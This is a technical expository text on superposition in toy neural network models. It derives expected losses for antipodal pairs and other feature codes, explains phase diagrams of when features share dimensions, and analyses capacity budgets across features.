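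In the first line, the signal and the crosstalk are inside the same ReLU and the same square. If the biases are zero and W_i·W_j is positive, the ReLU never changes the reading, and one can multiply out the square. The average error on feature i, leaving out its importance, is

(1/3)(1 − ||W_i||²)² + (1/3)(W_i·W_j)² − (1/2)(1 − ||W_i||²)(W_i·W_j)

The first part looks like feature benefit and the second like interference. The third contains both the feature's own length and its overlap with the other feature, so it belongs to neither. It can lower the loss, because positive crosstalk makes up for a weak signal. In the code [0.71, 0.71], each feature returns half of its own value plus half of the other's, and the third part cancels three quarters of the sum of the other two. In the linear model, the best bias removed such products by centring the features. With a ReLU, the bias also determines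 what gets cut off, so it can't be set only to centre the features.

Negative dot products are harder, because the ReLU sets the output to 0 for some pairs of values and not for others. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, gives the step that makes the integral solvable: integrate the reading only over the region where it is positive. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, carried out the calculation for two equally important features in one dimension without biases. If W = [w_1, w_2] and the two weights have opposite signs, the reading of feature 1 is positive only where |w_1| x_1 is greater than |w_2| x_2. When |w_1| is no larger than |w_2|, Gerraty's result for the average error on feature 1 simplifies to

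1/3 − |w_1|³ (3 − w_1²) / (12 |w_2|)

The 1/3 is the error if the model does not store feature 1. The rest is the reduction in error from storing it, which is the benefit in the ordinary sense. This reduction has |w_2| in its denominator, so the benefit of storing feature 1 shrinks as feature 2's vector gets longer. The reduction therefore cannot be written as a function of feature 1's length plus a separate function of the overlap.

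For the antipodal pair [1, −1], the formula gives 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 for each feature, and L_2 = 1/3. Storing a feature removes all of its error when it is active alone, but only half when the other feature is also active.

The antipodal pair returns the input (0.8, 0.6) as (0.2, 0). The first feature is too low by 0.6 because of crosstalk from the second. The second feature is missing from the output, and its squared error of 0.36 is the same as if the model had dropped it, even though its direction has length 1. One could reasonably count that error as interference or as a loss of feature benefit, so one can't label these errors unambiguously.

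The coupling also changes the best length. L_1 is lowest when both directions of an antipodal pair have a squared length of 1. By Gerraty's formula, L_2 is lowest at a squared length of 1.5, because a stronger signal makes up for some of what the other feature subtracts. The length that minimizes the pair's full expected loss therefore depends on how often both features are active.

The table compares L_1 and L_2 for several codes with directions of length 1, zero biases and equal importances.

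| Code | L_1, linear | L_1, ReLU | L_2, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features in one dimension: antipodal pair | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three features in a plane: antipodal pair and a dedicated dimension | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three features in a plane: triangle | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Four features in a plane: two antipodal pairs | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

With a ReLU, the two codes for three features, a triangle and an antipodal pair with a dedicated dimension, have the same L_1. L_2 is slightly higher for the triangle because all three of its pairs interfere, although each loses only 0.125, against 0.333 for the antipodal pair. With a linear readout, the triangle has the lower L_1, because L_1 then depends on the total size of the overlaps, regardless of sign.

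For absent features, the new difficulty is that crosstalk adds up before the ReLU and the square are applied. Suppose two active features with the value 1 each add 0.3 to the reading of a third, absent feature. Either one alone would cause a squared error of 0.09, but together they cause 0.36, twice the sum of the separate errors. A bias of −0.3 would remove the crosstalk from either feature alone, but would leave a false reading of 0.3 when both are active. If one of the two features added −0.3 instead, the crosstalk would cancel and the reading would be 0.

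In the triangle, as in the antipodal pair, equal values cancel completely. Shi and colleagues note that if all three features are active at the same value, no decoder can distinguish the input from an empty one.

Guo and colleagues instead separate the error on active features from the error on inactive ones. This split is exact for any number of active features, since every feature is either active or inactive on a given input. But the error on active features still combines signal and crosstalk, so the split doesn't identify what caused the error.

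### When one active feature is the typical case

L_1 is a good guide to the whole loss only if inputs with two or more active features are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that L_0 and L_1 dominate as S approaches 1. This is true for a fixed number of features, but how close S has to be to 1 depends on n. The ratio of inputs with two active features to inputs with one is

(n − 1)(1 − S) / (2S)

For sparse features this is roughly half of n(1 − S), the expected number of active features. That number has to be small, but it can be large even when S is high if n is large enough.

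When 1 − S = 0.05, each feature is active on one input in twenty. With five features, the expected number of active features is 0.25. Roe and Goldstein report that exactly one feature is active on about 20% of inputs, and more than one on about 2%. The remaining inputs have no active features. L_1 therefore applies to about nine in ten of the inputs with any active features.

With 400 features at the same sparsity, 20 are active on average, and fewer than one input in 30 million has at most one active feature, so L_1 describes almost none of the data. S would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.9994 to bring the expected number of active features back to 0.25. In the 10,000-feature model of Guo and colleagues, even S = 0.995 left 50 features active on average, enough for many features to disturb each reading at once.

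Rare inputs can still matter when L_1 is small. An antipodal pair with zero biases and directions of length 1 has no loss on empty inputs or on inputs with one active feature, so all of its loss comes from inputs with both features active. We can use L_1 to show that such a pair is much better than a code with positive overlaps, but not to measure the pair's loss.

The number n(1 − S) can also overstate the problem, because active features interfere with each other only if their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models often arrange features so that each overlaps with only a few others, which they note makes L_1 more important relative to the other terms. If the features fall into mutually orthogonal groups, the loss is exactly the sum of the groups' losses, and each group has its own expansion with its own n.

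Suppose a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs and drops the rest. At 1 − S = 0.05, about three stored features are active on an average input, but an active feature's partner is active only 5% of the time. Within each pair, inputs with one active feature are 38 times as common as inputs with two, so L_1 is a good guide to how each pair should be arranged, even though an average input has 20 active features out of 400.

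## When is it worth storing two features in one dimension?

With a ReLU readout, sharing a dimension is worthwhile if the features are rare enough and neither is much more important than the other. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability q. Storing the two features as an antipodal pair causes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability q² if they are independent. How small q has to be depends on the two importances, the values the features take, and the codes being compared.

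The calculations below compare the expected losses of two fixed codes for two independent features with the same q. The code W = [1, 0] drops feature 2, and W = [1, −1] stores both features as an antipodal pair. Training could produce a different code from these two.

### On/off features

Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and both importances are 1. If the model drops feature 2 and always outputs 0 for it, the squared error is 1 whenever feature 2 is active. This happens with probability q, so the expected loss is q.

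The antipodal pair makes an error only when both features are active. The features then cancel, so both outputs are 0 and each feature has a squared error of 1. The expected loss is therefore 2q².

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when 2q² is less than q, which means when q is below 1/2. At q = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 from sharing and 0.1 from dropping. At q = 0.01, the losses are 0.0002 and 0.01, so the advantage of sharing grows from a factor of 5 to a factor of 50. At q = 0.6, sharing gives the higher loss, 0.72 compared with 0.6.

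Shi and colleagues warn that this comparison somewhat overstates the first code's loss. A model that drops a feature can still use a bias to output the feature's average value, q. The loss for dropping the feature then falls from q to q(1 − q), so sharing has the lower loss only when q is below 1/3.

### Features that vary in strength

For the toy model's usual features, which are uniform between 0 and 1 when active, x² averages 1/3. With importances I_1 and I_2, dropping feature 2 and outputting 0 for it therefore costs

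I_2 q / 3

The antipodal pair again makes no error unless both features are active. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, as with the input (0.8, 0.6) earlier. For two independent uniform values, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability q², so sharing costs

(I_1 + I_2) q² / 6

If the model has to drop a feature, it should drop the less important one. Sharing therefore has the lower loss when

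q < 2 min(I_1, I_2) / (I_1 + I_2)

At equal importance the right-hand side is 1, so sharing is better unless both features are always active. The threshold for on/off features was lower, at 1/2, because two on/off features cancel completely when both are active, and the model loses both. Two uniform features usually cancel only in part, and their total error averages 1/3, the same as from dropping one of them.

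Sharing a dimension is less beneficial when the features differ in importance, because the errors are the same size for both. If feature 1 is ten times as important as feature 2, most of the loss from sharing comes from errors on feature 1, which would be reconstructed perfectly if it had the dimension to itself. Sharing still gives a lower loss when the less important feature has more than q/(2 − q) times the importance of the other. This threshold is about 5% at q = 0.1 and 0.5% at q = 0.01.

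Predicting the dropped feature by its mean, q/2, reduces the cost of dropping it to I_2 (q/3 − q²/4), its importance times its variance. Guo and colleagues use the same expression for unrepresented features in their theory of large toy models. With feature 2 as the one dropped, sharing now wins when

(I_1 + I_2) q² / 6 < I_2 (q/3 − q²/4)

Dividing by q and collecting terms gives

q < 4 I_2 / (2 I_1 + 5 I_2)

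which is 4/7, or about 0.57, at equal importance. The next table gives both thresholds for several importances of feature 2, with I_1 = 1. In the last two rows, feature 1 is the less important one, so the code that drops a feature is W = [0, 1] and the importances in the formula change places.

| Importance of feature 2 | Sharing wins below q = (dropped feature predicted as 0) | Sharing wins below q = (dropped feature predicted by its mean) |
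|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The mean makes little difference for rare features because it is close to 0. It matters much more for common features, as the expected losses at equal importance show.

| q | Drop one, predict 0 | Drop one, predict its mean | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
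| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

### Two kinds of interference

In all of these comparisons, the benefit of storing the second feature grows roughly in proportion to q, while the loss from interference grows with q². In an example from Nanda (2023), *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, each feature is present 1% of the time, so an antipodal pair is useful about 2% of the time, when one feature is present, and fails 0.01% of the time, when both are.

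Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of individual neurons in language models, give names to the two situations in which overlapping features can disturb each other:

- Alternating interference arises when one feature is present and the other is absent. The model has to recognise that the second feature is absent even though the first one affects its reading.
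- Simultaneous interference arises when both are present. The model has to recognise both, and must not mistake them for a single feature at twice its usual strength.

Suppose two on/off features, each independently active with probability q, share one dimension in the antipodal code. With a linear readout and no biases, an input with one active feature gives an output of −1 for the absent one, so alternating interference adds 2q(1 − q) to the expected loss. An input with both active gives two outputs of 0, so simultaneous interference adds 2q². The total is 2q. A ReLU changes the −1 outputs to 0, which removes the alternating part and leaves 2q².

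Gurnee and colleagues point out that the benefit of representing a feature and the loss from alternating interference are both linear in the activation probability, whereas the loss from simultaneous interference is quadratic. They infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a model uses superposition. This inference holds for a readout that can filter out most alternating interference. With the linear readout, however, alternating interference alone adds more loss than dropping a feature does whenever q is below 1/2.

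Toy Models of Superposition predicts that the nonlinear functions in language models will handle alternating interference fairly well, because they have to tell a high reading from a low one. Simultaneous interference is harder. If two directions overlap positively, the reading for a feature is medium when it is active alone and high when both are active. The model has to treat the medium and high readings as the same, but distinguish them from the low reading that occurs when only the other feature is active.

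Gurnee and colleagues also argue that continuous features suffer more from interference than on/off features, since a small value of the right feature can look like a large value of the wrong one. But in the thresholds above, at equal importance, uniform features can share a dimension at higher values of q than on/off features can. The two results are compatible because their argument is about alternating interference, which doesn't occur in an antipodal pair with a ReLU.

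If two features never occur together, they cause no simultaneous interference. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors", which can't both end at the same position in a text. An antipodal pair would store two such features without loss, however common they were.

Much larger toy models show the same contrast between linear and quadratic loss. In Guo and colleagues' 10,000-feature models, the loss grew about linearly with the average number of active features when the model left out most features, and about quadratically when it stored them all.

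### The phase diagram for two features

Elhage and colleagues tested how rarity and importance affect whether a model drops a feature or stores two in one dimension. They trained ReLU models with two features and one hidden dimension. The first feature always had an importance of 1. They varied the importance of the second, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10, and the activation probability of both features from 1.0 down to 0.01. They call the activation probability axis sparsity, but 1.0 is its dense end. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest to reduce noise.

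They then plotted whether the models left out the extra feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. They call the plot a phase diagram, after the physics charts that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. A theoretical diagram next to it shows which of the codes [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] has the lowest calculated loss at each point.

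Both diagrams have three regions with sharp boundaries, whose expected locations follow from the formulas above. At q = 0.01, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss at all importances from 0.1 to 10. As q rises, the model drops the extra feature if it is much less important than the first, and gives it the whole dimension if it is much more important. At either end of the importance range, sharing stops at about q = 0.16 or 0.18, depending on how one calculates the loss from a dropped feature. Sharing extends to the highest q when the features are equally important, up to q = 4/7 if the model predicts dropped features by their means.

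Elhage and colleagues describe the change at a boundary as first-order. The loss curves of two codes cross there, so the lowest achievable loss has a kink and the best weights jump. If I_2 = 0.5 and a dropped feature is predicted as 0, the curves cross at q = 2/3, where both codes have a loss of 0.11. As q rises past that point, the best code changes from the pair to the one that drops feature 2, and the slope of the lowest loss with respect to q falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The weight on feature 2 jumps from −1 to 0, while the loss itself stays continuous.

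The theoretical diagram had to show a jump of this kind because it compares a finite list of codes. The trained models are better evidence of an abrupt change, since their weights could take any values. Two outside researchers, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and Tom McGrath of DeepMind, reproduced the phase diagrams. Sachan also reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, and that some functions seem to encourage sharing more than others. The boundaries therefore depend on the ReLU as well as on the features.

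### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features and two dimensions. The extra feature is now the third, and the other two have equal importance. Their theoretical diagram compares four codes. The losses in this table are for zero biases and uniform features with importances 1, 1 and I.

| Code | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | I q/3 |
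| Drop one of the other two | q/3 |
| Pair the extra feature with one of the others | (1 + I) q²/6 |
| Pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension | q²/3 |

If the extra feature is less important than the others, one of the others has a dimension to itself and adds nothing to the loss. The extra feature either shares the remaining dimension or is not represented, so the thresholds are the same as for two features.

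With two dimensions, the extra feature gets its own dimension at every q once its importance exceeds 1. The other two features can share the remaining dimension, which adds a loss of q²/3 regardless of how important the extra feature is. They share it up to q = 4/7 if the model predicts a dropped feature by its mean. With only one dimension, a feature ten times as important as the other still had to share when both were rare.

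Elhage and colleagues did not include a code in which all three features share the plane. The obvious candidate is the unit triangle. By the same method, its expected loss with zero biases is

(2 + I)(q²/8 + q³/24)

At equal importance, the triangle's loss is 0.375q² + 0.125q³, compared with 0.333q² for an antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension. The triangle doesn't have the lowest loss of the five codes at any importance, so leaving it out made no difference at these lengths.

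### Codes missing from the list

McGrath's comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues replaces the list of codes for two features and one dimension with an exact formula for the expected loss. The formula works for any pair of weights, sparsity and relative importance, but leaves out the biases. McGrath used it to plot the loss as a surface over the two weights and look for its lowest points. Some of these were close to codes on the list, but others were at weights the list had missed.

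First, the best weights can lie between the listed codes. When feature 2 has an importance of 0.1 and q = 0.18, almost exactly on the boundary between dropping and sharing, W = [1, 0] and W = [1, −1] both have a loss of about 0.0060. The code W = [1, −0.8] has a lower loss, 0.0055. It returns only 64% of feature 2 when that feature is active alone, but when both are active it subtracts less from feature 1, which is ten times as important. McGrath found that in some cases the minimum of the loss moves smoothly as the sparsity changes. This explains why the trained diagram is blurry around the triple point, where the three regions meet.

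The second finding is a regime where the two weights are nearly equal and have the same sign, W ≈ [0.71, 0.71]. McGrath calls it the "confused feature" regime, because the model's single dimension doesn't show which feature is active. It occurs when both features are common and important. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features merge like this, but replied that they had not realised uncorrelated features could too.

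The aligned code outputs the average of the two values, (x_1 + x_2)/2, for both features, so each output is wrong by half the difference between the values. At equal importance, its expected loss is q/3 − q²/4, the same as for a code that drops one feature and predicts it by its mean. Without biases, W = [1, 0] can't make that prediction and its loss is q/3, so the aligned code has a lower loss at every q. It also has a lower loss than the antipodal code W = [1, −1] when q is above 4/7. Optimizing the common length of the antipodal pair moves the crossover only slightly, to about 0.58.

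The aligned code does well here because it captures the features' average values. When both features are common, they are usually well above 0, and a model without biases has to use its one dimension to represent that. With biases, the aligned code loses this advantage and, at equal importance, only ties with dropping a feature, as it does in the linear model. The models in the phase diagram had biases, so the confused regime is more relevant to the model without biases than to that diagram.

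McGrath also found that some loss surfaces have two separate minima, even when a code and the same code with both signs reversed are counted as one. The change from the antipodal to the confused code appears to be a jump from one minimum to the other. Near such a jump, the lower minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction, so training reaches it from far fewer starting points. Discarding one model in ten would not correct for this if most of the ten ended up in the higher minimum.

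Biases also affect whether dropping a feature is better than storing both. The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing a code that uses a bias with an antipodal pair that doesn't. If the pair can also use biases and shorter directions, dropping a feature never gives a lower loss when the two are equally important.

For on/off features with q = 0.4, dropping one and predicting its mean gives a loss of 0.24, while storing both as a plain antipodal pair gives 0.32. Shortening the pair's directions to 0.83 and adding a bias of 0.31 to each output lowers its loss to 0.22. The readout is still exact when only one feature is active. When neither or both are active, it outputs 0.31 for each feature, a compromise between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the two cases are. With the best length and bias, the pair has a lower loss than dropping a feature at every q below 1/2, so the threshold of 1/3 no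 longer applies.

For uniform features, the result follows from a tie in the linear model, where W = [0.71, −0.71] with a bias of q/2 on each output has exactly the same loss as dropping a feature and predicting its mean. With this W, some outputs are negative when one feature is much stronger than the other. Adding the ReLU changes these to 0, which reduces the error. Dropping a feature produces no negative outputs, so the ReLU doesn't reduce its error. Sharing the dimension therefore has lower loss at every q below 1.

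For common features of equal importance, sharing a dimension and dropping a feature can give nearly the same loss. At q = 0.6, this shared code has a loss of 0.106, compared with 0.110 for dropping a feature. At q = 0.8, the difference is only about 0.3%. Even small imperfections in training could therefore determine which code a model learns.

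## How should limited dimensions be divided among many features?

With two features and one dimension, one can compare the possible codes individually, but with many features there are too many codes to compare. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the m dimensions as a budget. Each feature receives some fraction of a dimension, its capacity, and the capacities add up to at most m. The best division gives each extra bit of capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If extra capacity helps a feature less the more it already has, features share dimensions. If it helps more, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

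### Capacity and its upper limit

The capacity of feature i is

C_i = ||W_i||⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum in the denominator includes the j = i term, ||W_i||⁴, which equals the numerator. The other terms are never negative, so C_i is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if W_i is orthogonal to every other feature direction. If the model drops a feature completely, the formula becomes 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity in a slightly different form and called it feature dimensionality.

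A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1. In the antipodal pair W = [1, −1], each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If one vector is shorter, as in W = [1, −0.8], the capacities are 0.61 and 0.39, which still add up to 1.

The aligned code [0.71, 0.71] also gives each feature a capacity of 1/2, although no readout can distinguish its two features. Capacity depends on the size of the overlaps, not their sign. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes only the code's geometry, not how accurately a particular decoder can recover a feature.

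For a linear readout of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the capacity C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its reading. This is the fraction of the feature's variance that the reading explains when optimally rescaled.

After rescaling, the error in output i is 1 − C_i, in units of the feature's variance, so the errors add up to n minus the total capacity. We know from the linear model that no linear readout can bring this sum below n − m, so the total capacity is at most m.

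Scherlis and colleagues prove the limit with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that compares each feature's capacity with its leverage score, a standard measure of how much one column contributes to the space the columns span. A feature's capacity never exceeds its leverage score, and the scores sum to the rank of W, which is at most m.

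A code can leave part of its m dimensions unused. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, so their total is 1.6 rather than 2. To use all m dimensions, the features must form mutually orthogonal groups, with the directions in each group spread evenly over that group's dimensions. Within each group, a feature's capacity is then proportional to its squared length. Ivanov and colleagues found that total capacity was close to m in 3,200 trained ReLU autoencoders.

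Scherlis and colleagues also prove that any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible. The geometry alone therefore does not restrict how a model can divide its dimensions, and the remaining problem is to find the division with the lowest loss.

### A network that adds up squares

To get a loss they could solve exactly, Scherlis and colleagues changed both the task and the activation function. The features are still independent, but they now have mean 0 and variance 1, so they can be negative. The target is a single number,

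y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network writes the features into m neurons, squares the value of each neuron, and adds up the squares and a bias:

ỹ = ||Wx||² + b

With one neuron per feature, the network could compute the target exactly. With fewer neurons than features, it can only approximate it.

The autoencoder has to return every feature separately, so it is a model of how a network stores and recovers information. The quadratic network returns only a total, and it models how a few shared neurons can do a computation that would otherwise take one neuron per feature.

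Importance is also set by v_i, which is part of the target, instead of by I_i, which weights an error. The ideal squared length of W_i is therefore v_i instead of 1, and dropping a feature adds to the loss in proportion to v_i². A feature with v_i = 2 thus corresponds roughly to one with an importance of 4 in the autoencoder.

With the best bias, the expected squared error is exactly

E[L] = (E[x⁴] − 1) Σ_i (||W_i||² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

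The first sum is a feature benefit term and the second is an interference term, as in the linear autoencoder. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the second to "hallucinated correlations", meaning that the output varies with products such as x_i x_j, which do not appear in the target.

The weights in front of the two sums come from variances. If the length of W_i is wrong, the error is proportional to x_i², whose variance is E[x⁴] − 1. If W_i and W_j overlap, the error contains 2(W_i·W_j) x_i x_j, and x_i x_j has variance 1. The bias removes the average error, and these errors are uncorrelated because the features are independent.

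For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the fourth moment E[x⁴] is its kurtosis, written κ below. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and is high if most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values, so sparsity raises it. A feature that is active with probability q, and uniform over a symmetric range when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5q), which is 1.8 for a dense feature (q = 1) and 18 at q = 0.1. The weight on the feature benefit term therefore rises from 0.8 to 17, while the weight on interference stays at 2.

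A direction of the wrong length causes an error whenever its feature is active, but an overlap between two directions causes an error only when both features are active. Sparsity therefore affects which code is best, unlike in the linear autoencoder.

### Where the next bit of capacity should go

Write p_i for the squared length ||W_i||². By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps between feature i and all other features add up to p_i²(1/C_i − 1). Putting this into the loss gives

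E[L] = Σ_i [ (κ − 1)(p_i − v_i)² + 2p_i² (1/C_i − 1) ]

The loss is now a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature, and each contribution depends only on that feature's own length and capacity. This is what makes the model solvable. For a given capacity, the best squared length is

p_i = (κ − 1) v_i C_i / (2 + (κ − 3) C_i)

The marginal benefit of capacity is the rate at which the loss falls as a feature gets more of it. At the best length, it is

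2 (p_i / C_i)² = 2 [ (κ − 1) v_i / (2 + (κ − 3) C_i) ]²

This is positive for any feature that matters at all, so the best code uses the whole budget.

Suppose two features are both partly represented, with marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.02, so the division was not optimal. At the optimum, all partly represented features must therefore have the same marginal benefit. Features with a whole dimension may be above this threshold because they cannot use more capacity, and features that the model drops may be below it because they have no capacity to reassign.

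Scherlis and colleagues note that this rule holds for any definition of capacity, not just theirs, as long as more capacity never increases the loss and every permitted division of the budget has a code that produces it.

The table gives the marginal benefit for a feature of importance 1 at three kurtosis values. For features that are uniform when active, these values correspond to activation probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and about 0.16.

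| Capacity | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At κ = 11, giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns. The first small amount of capacity reduces the loss 25 times as much as the last, so it is better to give many features a little capacity before giving any one of them a whole dimension. If two features of importance 1 compete for one dimension, dropping one gives a loss of 10, while sharing equally gives a loss of only 3.3.

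At κ = 2, returns to capacity increase. Two features with half a dimension each have equal marginal benefits, but this balance is unstable. Moving a little capacity from one to the other raises the recipient's marginal benefit and lowers the other's. Moving more therefore reduces the loss further, until one feature has the whole dimension. The loss is 1 when one feature is dropped and 1.33 when the two share the dimension. With more features, the m most important each get a dedicated dimension and the model drops the rest.

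The switch comes at κ = 3, where the marginal benefit is constant. If the features are equally important, every division of the full budget has the same loss at that value, as in the linear autoencoder. For features that are Gaussian when active, κ is 3/q, so any sparsity makes sharing worthwhile.

### Six features in three dimensions

Above κ = 3, we can solve the rule for the capacities. All features that share dimensions have the same ratio of squared length to capacity, which we can call r, and

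C_i = ((κ − 1) v_i / r − 2) / (κ − 3)

If this value is above 1, the feature gets a whole dimension, and if it is below 0, the model drops the feature. Requiring the capacities to add up to m determines r.

Take six features, three dimensions and κ = 11. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. If all six share, the capacities add up to 3 when

r = 10(5 + V) / 36

At V = 1, r is 1.67 and each feature gets (10/1.67 − 2)/8 = 0.5, half a dimension, as one would expect from symmetry. For other values of V, the sixth feature gets

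C_6 = (36V / (5 + V) − 2) / 8

This reaches 1 at V = 50/26, or about 1.92, and 0 at V = 10/34, or about 0.29.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

As the sixth feature becomes more important, it gradually takes a little capacity from each of the others, and none of them loses all of its capacity.

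Scherlis and colleagues drew a phase diagram of the sixth feature's capacity, with its relative importance V on one axis and sparsity on the other. When the features are dense enough for κ to be 3 or less, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1. When they are sparser, the feature shares dimensions with others over a range of V that widens with sparsity. The lower end of this range falls towards 0 roughly in proportion to 1/κ, so the model stores increasingly unimportant features. The upper end rises only to V = 5/2, because capacity is proportional to importance for very sparse features.

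Because of this upper limit, a feature more than 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets its own dimension, however rare the features are.

More generally, among the features that share dimensions, the most important can be at most (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. This factor is 5 at κ = 11 and 50 at κ = 101. When importances vary widely, the model therefore gives whole dimensions to the most important features, drops the least important, and divides the remaining dimensions among the rest. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies a similar budget to features whose importance falls off as a power law. In that model too, the best division isolates the most important features well and partly isolates less important ones.

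### Trained networks

The formulas describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Scherlis and colleagues therefore trained networks with six features and either three or five neurons. Besides squaring, they tried ReLU and GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and changed the function in the target to match.

The results matched the general shape of the predicted diagram in every case. Dense features jumped sharply between no capacity and a whole dimension, while sparse features changed more smoothly, with a region where they shared dimensions. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on the squaring function, although only the quadratic network has formulas for the exact boundaries.

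They also trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with the same three activation functions. Its diagrams differed in two ways. First, the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2 over a large region instead of changing steadily, which presumably means the feature was part of an antipodal pair. Second, the region of sharing was wider. With six features in three dimensions, but not in five, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

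The loss of the antipodal pair explains the second difference. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs. If the most important feature, with importance V, has a dimension to itself, the other five must fit into two. A plane holds only four features without positive overlap. If the model drops the fifth, this adds q/3 to the loss. Pairing it with the important feature instead adds (1 + V)q²/6, which is less when V is below 2/q − 1, or 199 at q = 0.01.

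Arranging five features in a pentagon would give a lower loss than dropping one, so the real limit is lower. But the pentagon's positive overlaps also add a loss proportional to q when features are rare, so the limit still grows without bound as q falls. This problem doesn't arise in five dimensions, because two of the less important features can form a pair and leave a dimension free. The important feature then gets its own dimension once V is above 1, as it did with three features in two dimensions.

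### What does not carry over to the ReLU autoencoder

The threshold at κ = 3 is specific to the quadratic loss. Shi and colleagues say that anyone applying it elsewhere must first specify the moment, the centring of the features and the objective. The threshold can fail in a ReLU autoencoder with two equally important features. At q = 0.5, features that are uniform between 0 and 1 when active have a kurtosis of about 2.4 after centring, so by the quadratic threshold they should not share a dimension. Yet representing them as an antipodal pair gives a lower loss than dropping one and predicting its mean.

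Features with kurtosis above the threshold can also fail to share dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used squared error to train a network on features that were each active only about 2% of the time, which implies a kurtosis of roughly 50 or more. The network ignored half of these features. It may not have reached its lowest possible loss, but the result suggests that high kurtosis is not sufficient for sharing.

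The marginal-benefit rule is more general because it is a condition for dividing any budget well. But nobody has a formula for the marginal benefit in the ReLU autoencoder, whose loss does not separate into one contribution per feature. The loss also depends on the signs of the overlaps, which capacity ignores, so two codes with the same lengths and capacities can have different losses.

For example, a model can store six equally important features in three dimensions as three antipodal pairs, or along the six axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with 20 faces. If all directions have the same length, every feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both arrangements, and the quadratic network has the same loss. But in the icosahedral arrangement, some directions have positive dot products no matter which end of each axis is used. With a ReLU readout and no biases, a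 single active feature then causes false readings of others, whereas with antipodal pairs it causes none.

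## Which features share dimensions, and in what arrangement?

Capacity measures how much of a dimension each feature gets, but not which features share or how their directions are arranged. For independent features, the loss largely determines both. As features become rarer, those only just important enough to store start sharing first, and the most important start last. Features that share tend to form small groups at right angles to one another, most often antipodal pairs. Trained models mostly show these patterns, but some exact arrangements depend on very small differences in loss.

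### The order in which features start to share

The calculation for two features and one dimension extends to many features if we allow the model only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. Suppose there are 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature is 30% less important than the one before. When the features are dense, the five most important each get their own dimension. As they become rarer, the first change that lowers the loss is to add feature 6, the most important of those left out, by pairing it with feature 5. Pairing it with feature 5 adds the least loss because the loss from sharing grows with the partner's importance, and feature 5 is the least important of the five.

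Feature 6 is 0.7 times as important as feature 5. By the earlier threshold, with dropped features predicted by their means, having the two share a dimension lowers the loss when q is below 0.51. If feature 7 is added, feature 4 can no longer have a dimension to itself. Feature 4 is almost three times as important as feature 7, so this change lowers the loss only at a lower q. The later steps follow the same pattern.

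| Features that share | Features with a dedicated dimension | Worthwhile below q = |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 7 | 1 to 3 | 0.37 |
| 3 to 8 | 1 and 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 to 9 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 to 10 | none | 0.07 |

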